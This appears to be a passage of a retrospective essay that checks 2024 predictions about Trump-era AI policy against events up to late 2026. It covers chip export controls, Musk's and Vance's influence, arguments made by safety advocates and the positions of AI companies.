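The administration tightened the controls three days before Mast published the records. On 16 November BIS announced a rule on renting out computing power, effective on the 19th. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is a combined score of 12 million, equal to about 760 H200s at 15,800 each, which is a small data centre by current standards.

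The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Lutnick considered the risk of diversion there higher than normal (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Most buyers with American headquarters are exempt. In the same document, BIS finally repealed most of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

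A scandal sped up the rule. US investigators were examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang resigned the week before the announcement after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to the company. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

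A foreign data centre may need a licence to rent Tencent the equivalent of 800 H200s, even though BIS has already approved the sale of 75,000 Nvidia chips to Tencent. There is some logic to this, since data centres abroad can hold newer chips that the United States does not sell to China, and officials at least learn who the customer is from a licence application. Many members of Congress want firmer limits. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to write control of remote access into law, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China.

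### Whether the controls tightened

The forecast of tighter controls was wrong about direct sales to China. By early 2026 the government was approving chips that Biden's rules had been written to keep out. The forecast was also wrong about chips in third countries for eighteen months, then partly right once the Megaspeed affair had made the gap in the controls embarrassing. Friedland's narrower prediction was more accurate, because the limits of 2022 and 2023 still determine which chips need a licence, although BIS has changed how readily it grants one.

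The forecasters had read Trump's hostility to China correctly but assumed that it meant withholding chips. He also saw chips as goods to sell, a source of revenue and something to bargain with during a trade truce, and appointing China hawks did not settle which approach he would take. This makes Brundage's warning about too little regulation seem more justified. An administration that wanted to beat China made the main cuts to the controls, and members of its own party led the objections.

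## How safety advocates and AI companies read the result

Trump had said so little about AI that people trying to predict his policy mostly looked at his advisers, who disagreed. Elon Musk wanted the government to monitor AI companies, while JD Vance, the vice president-elect, thought safety rules would mainly protect the biggest firms. Safety advocates' optimism in November 2024 depended a good deal on which of the two they expected Trump to listen to.

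### Elon Musk

Musk was the main reason for optimism. He ran an AI company, xAI, and Trump had described him as an adviser on AI as early as June. The week before the vote, Musk called AI a "significant existential threat" and put the chance that it "goes bad" at 10 to 20 per cent, as Transformer reported. He had also supported SB 1047, which would have applied to xAI.

Mowshowitz was less hopeful. He thought Musk understood both the risk of extinction and the incompetence of governments but had "many very bad takes" on what to do about them. He also expected Musk to "mostly get boxed out from real power". He thought this could still go well if others in the administration cared so little about AI safety that they let Musk have it as a consolation prize.

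Musk had a lot of power, but he did not use it to get AI regulated. He spent 130 days as a special government employee leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut federal staff and spending. *Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (2025), a hostile account of that period from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, lists xAI among his conflicts of interest. Trump ended the reporting duty on his first day in office, when Musk was about as close to him as he would ever be, so any argument Musk made for keeping it failed.

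He left DOGE on 30 May 2025, according to Iwayemi (2026), in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*. Within days he was calling for Trump's impeachment, and Trump said he had "lost his mind". The two later made up. Musk reportedly put about $366 million into the 2026 midterms, all of it for Republicans, and in October Trump gave him a National Medal of Science, as thatnoisytrump.com (2026) recounts in *What did Musk get from Trump?*

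Musk's money did not visibly buy him any influence over AI regulation. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development under close oversight. Musk reposted it with the words "Dario is right", according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026), but Trump dismissed the idea. Three weeks later Musk announced that SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI, would be renamed SpaceXSI, after Trump's order to call AI "super intelligence" (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*). Mowshowitz was right about Musk's power over AI safety policy, though wrong about his power in general.

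### JD Vance and the investors

At a Senate hearing in 2024, before he joined the ticket, Vance said that chief executives of large technology companies kept coming to Congress to talk about "terrible safety dangers", and that rules made in a hurry would help those companies, not consumers. He favored open-source AI instead. That March he had called left-wing bias, spread by partisans through AI, one of the technology's biggest risks and written, "The solution is open source."

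A new rule can hurt a start-up more than an incumbent, because both pay much the same for lawyers and auditors. But this is a much weaker argument against the rules that safety advocates wanted in 2024. The Biden order's threshold exempted almost everyone except the largest developers, and SB 1047 covered only models that cost a great deal to train.

But Vance was only partly on the industry's side. GZERO Media's *Vance offers AI contradictions* noted that he considered talk of existential risk a lobbying tactic but admired Lina Khan, Biden's antitrust regulator, who supported regulating AI. Mowshowitz wrote that Vance "hates big tech with a true passion" and thought the party's hostility to these companies could lead to several outcomes.

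The positions of the investors around Trump were clearer. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had said he was backing Trump because of Trump's stance on AI. According to Transformer, Peter Thiel, Vance's mentor, had once worried about AI risk but by 2024 worried more about China winning the AI race.

Vance confirmed the more pessimistic reading in February 2025, when he told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He also repeated his warning about incumbents who ask for regulation. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration. On the same trip, Vance compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, dangerous in the wrong hands but a tool for "liberty and prosperity in the right hands".

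Vance was still making the argument about incumbents in September 2026, when he told reporters that several AI companies' requests for oversight felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). Two weeks later he said that AI would not turn into Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, but he called hacking the "most obvious negative use case" of frontier models. He left a little room for new evidence, saying he wanted to try competition and existing product liability law first and "build it out from there" if they failed (IANS, *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, 2026).

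### Other advisers with concerns about AI

Later in November the Center for AI Safety collected encouraging remarks by other people close to Trump. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., his choice for health secretary, wanted treaties to "protect humanity" from AI. Tulsi Gabbard, his choice for director of national intelligence, compared an AI arms race to a nuclear one, with "no winners". Mike Waltz, the incoming national security adviser, wanted "some regulatory structure" before AI's full breakout. Vivek Ramaswamy, who was to lead DOGE with Musk, thought developers should be liable for harm their algorithms cause. The broadcaster Tucker Carlson said that if AI was bad for people, "we should strangle it in its crib right now".

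A reader objected that the newsletter didn't disclose that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, was a safety adviser to Musk's company xAI. The reader added that Musk had a financial stake in AI and had also shown interest in deregulating it. The objection is fair, because the newsletter called Musk the most prominent safety advocate close to Trump, and readers needed to know about this connection to judge that claim.

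The selection was a bigger problem, because the centre looked for "promising perspectives" and left out Vance and Andreessen. Readers could not tell from the list which side was stronger. Most of the people on it were also headed for jobs that had little to do with AI, and Ramaswamy left DOGE at once to run for governor of Ohio. Waltz was the exception. Trump made him one of the three advisers in charge of reviewing Biden's AI policies and writing the action plan, but removed him in May 2025, two months before the plan came out.

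The other two advisers were Michael Kratsios and David Sacks. Kratsios had been chief technology officer in Trump's first administration and then a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies training data. Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Neither Transformer's survey of Trump's circle nor the Center for AI Safety's list mentioned Sacks.

Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, was on the list for recommending "Situational Awareness", a series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. She called it an "excellent and important read". Mowshowitz took this as a sign that somebody near Trump understood what was coming. But Aschenbrenner argues that AGI is dangerous and imminent, and also that the United States must build it before China. A reader could easily absorb only the second point, and Transformer suspected that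 the Trumps might.

### The case for Republicans

The economist Samuel Hammond published "The EA Case for Trump 2024" before the vote. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) He started from the chance that AGI would arrive during the next presidency. He then drew on the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins, who describe the Democrats as a coalition of social groups and the Republicans as the vehicle of an ideological movement. The risks from AGI were still mostly theoretical, so no large group of voters or workers was demanding protection from them. Hammond concluded that Democrats would attend to whatever their interest groups cared about, such as bias or jobs, while Republicans could act on principle.

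His model was Operation Warp Speed, Trump's 2020 programme to speed up Covid vaccines. He argued that no lobby had asked for it and that it came from the convictions of economists in the administration. He also thought many Republicans had their own reasons to fear AI: libertarians feared surveillance, populists feared for what it means to be human, and evangelical Christians had religious worries.

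After the election, the policy writer Dean Ball complained in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* that the Biden administration had treated every problem as an occasion to work on all the others. His main example was NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which advises companies to consult environmental groups, advocacy groups and many others about trade-offs involving equity and "the planet". The framework was voluntary, but states had begun to write it into law. Ball believed that this approach had turned many Republicans against AI safety as a whole, so much that some wanted to close the AI Safety Institute.

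He argued that a Republican administration could treat catastrophic risk as a narrow scientific problem, hire good technical people and "let them cook". He said this was an opportunity, not a prediction. It would take "effort, statesmanship, and, probably, compromise", and he expected Trump's wider AI policy to be sceptical of regulation.

Ball joined the White House science office in April 2025, helped write the AI Action Plan and left that August. The plan follows his argument quite closely, both in what it cuts from NIST's framework and in the model testing it keeps.

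In November 2024 he also wrote that any replacement for the Biden order should preserve the reporting requirements for frontier labs, but Trump did not keep them. In *AI #91*, Mowshowitz had agreed with him and made this his test of the new administration. Mowshowitz wrote that he would have "a lot of hope going forward" if Trump effectively kept the requirements, and that if not, "it's pretty terrible".

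In the spring of 2025, *Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump* reviewed Hammond's essay and two others. It found his arguments not very specific but gave him credit for the focus on China he had wanted. Hammond admitted that "we've been mostly sampling from the left tail" (the bad end of the possible outcomes), but his official position was still "too soon to tell". Richard Hanania, who had backed Trump on economic grounds, now called his vote a mistake. A commenter complained that the review hardly judged anything.

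Its best point was that all three writers had thought too much about the Republican Party and too little about Trump. The events of 2026 support this. Republicans in Congress behaved somewhat as Hammond had predicted. Obernolte worked with a Democrat on the FRONTIER Act, and in June Senator Josh Hawley published the essay "AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It" in The Free Press (2026). Even Vance voiced the religious worries, telling a Christian podcaster that he sensed "really weird spiritual dark energy" at some AI companies, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). But Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy", Global News (2026) reported.

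### Racing China, and changing Trump's mind

Mowshowitz was dismissive of the most common "AI safety case for Trump" that he came across. He said its supporters mainly thought that staying ahead of China mattered more than safety, and he compared this to a monkey rushing to grab a poisoned banana before another monkey gets it. In his view, the United States had to stay ahead and also avoid the dangers of AI, and winning the race would not by itself make AI safe.

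Some of Trump's sympathisers also had doubts about the AI race. Later that month, a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Hammond warned that such a program could speed up development while people still understood little about controlling these systems, and might provoke China into attacking Taiwan. Ball was disappointed that the commission's report, at almost 800 pages, gave no justification for its top recommendation. Mowshowitz quoted both men with approval.

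He found a different argument for Trump more persuasive. Trump and Vance were decisive and had changed their minds before, so they might adopt better positions once the dangers became obvious. He also mentioned a "Nixon Goes to China" effect. Richard Nixon could visit communist China in 1972 because nobody could accuse such a committed anti-communist of being soft, and a Republican president might similarly win his party's support for AI rules that it would have rejected from Harris.

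A week after the vote, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi's POV*, Zvi Mowshowitz described a wide range of possible outcomes. In a good one, Trump would reissue most of Biden's AI order without its left-leaning parts, and Democrats would help a Republican Congress pass an AI law. In a bad one, Republicans would come to see all AI safety as "woke" and believe that open models could never be dangerous. He thought Trump brought more risk of disaster than Harris but also more potential benefit. Like Hammond, he pointed to Operation Warp Speed, a decision he thought outweighed everything else Trump had done up to then.

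This argument is hard to refute because Trump can always change his mind. Robert Wright, the author of the newsletter Nonzero, was still making a version of it in February 2026. He argued that Trump cared more about his approval rating than about any ideology. Wright thought a frightening enough AI accident could therefore push Trump into a deal with China on AI safety, though he admitted that this hopeful scenario required a calamity.

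Trump has not so far played the part of Nixon. The hacking incidents of July 2026 were a small test of the idea, and he responded with voluntary measures. By September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of Xi Jinping, China's leader. Congress has come closer to the consensus Mowshowitz imagined. After the 2026 midterms, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw support for strict AI rules among members of Congress, but noted that any bill would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation.

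### The pessimists

Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, told Mowshowitz that before the election he had thought Trump was too unpredictable and untrustworthy to be president when AGI might arrive. He still thought so afterwards, though people like Hammond had tempted him to be somewhat optimistic.

Two days after the vote, the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI safety laws, published *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024). The group expected "minimal federal AI oversight" and thought that voluntary commitments by companies could become the main form of control. It expected states and other countries to then make their own rules, which might leave companies with more paperwork than a federal law would have.

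This forecast has proved more accurate than any of the hopeful ones. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The group feared that repeal could end the AI Safety Institute's testing of models before release, but the testing continued.

Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, thought Musk might steer Trump towards regulation or have "a huge falling out" with him, and Vance might lead on AI or end up on the sidelines. "The only certainty is uncertainty," he concluded, and Mowshowitz repeated the line. Hashim's caution about individuals was sensible, and Musk and Trump did fall out. But he was too cautious about the policy, since he had found the same two themes, light regulation and competition with China, almost everywhere he looked.

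### The companies

Anthropic published "The Case for Targeted Regulation" on 31 October, a few days before the vote. It argued that governments had about 18 months to act before their chance to prevent serious harm began to shrink. Anthropic wanted a simple law that would require developers to publish safety policies like its own, which requires stronger safeguards as models gain more dangerous abilities. It also wanted the law to reward companies for making these policies good. Anthropic preferred a federal law but doubted that Congress would act in time.

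Mowshowitz was glad to have Anthropic on board but also exasperated. He said its position "sounds like SB 1047", a bill that Anthropic had supported only weakly when it mattered. Anthropic explained that the bill had lacked a critical mass of support. Mowshowitz called that explanation "rather weak sauce", since the bill had passed both houses of California's legislature. He wanted to know what Anthropic would have written differently, but the company did not say.

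The 18 months ran out at the end of April 2026 without a federal law. The hacking incidents followed that July, so the warning was about right.

In a joint memo that Transformer covered the same week, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz asked for rules that "focus on the application and misuse of technology" and for protection for open source. Such rules would punish someone who uses AI to commit fraud but would not restrict how a company trains or releases a model.

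Regulating the use of AI is reasonable for ordinary harms, because a court can punish the offender and compensate the victim. It works badly for catastrophes, because nobody can compensate the victims afterwards. Anthropic added that a developer who releases a general-purpose model cannot decide what people do with it. Mowshowitz thought the investors would regret getting the rules they wanted, because rules on every use of AI would fall on the many small companies that build products with it, which the memo was meant to help. The few developers of frontier models would carry on as before.

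The companies also differed in how they responded to Trump's win. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, congratulated him and stressed that America must keep its lead in AI with "democratic values". Mowshowitz read this as "full racing speed ahead". He recalled that in 2023 Altman had argued that building AGI early would be safer because there would be fewer spare chips, which would slow progress and leave time to solve the technical problems. Now Altman was asking for as many chips as possible. Anthropic did not congratulate Trump, and its co-founder Jack Clark said only that "Anthropic will work with the Trump Administration".

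Altman's warmth seemed to bring quick results. The day after the inauguration, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a huge data centre project, at the White House, and Trump promised to help with its power supply. But by September 2026, Altman had backed a call by Anthropic's Amodei for independent supervision of AI development, industry-wide rules and an international agreement, and had warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel", as Sunil reported.

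Later that month the companies settled for Trump's voluntary accord. On 3 December their leaders and the administration's AI task force set the first deadlines under it, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. This is a version of the independent supervision Amodei had asked for, but the accord is not binding.
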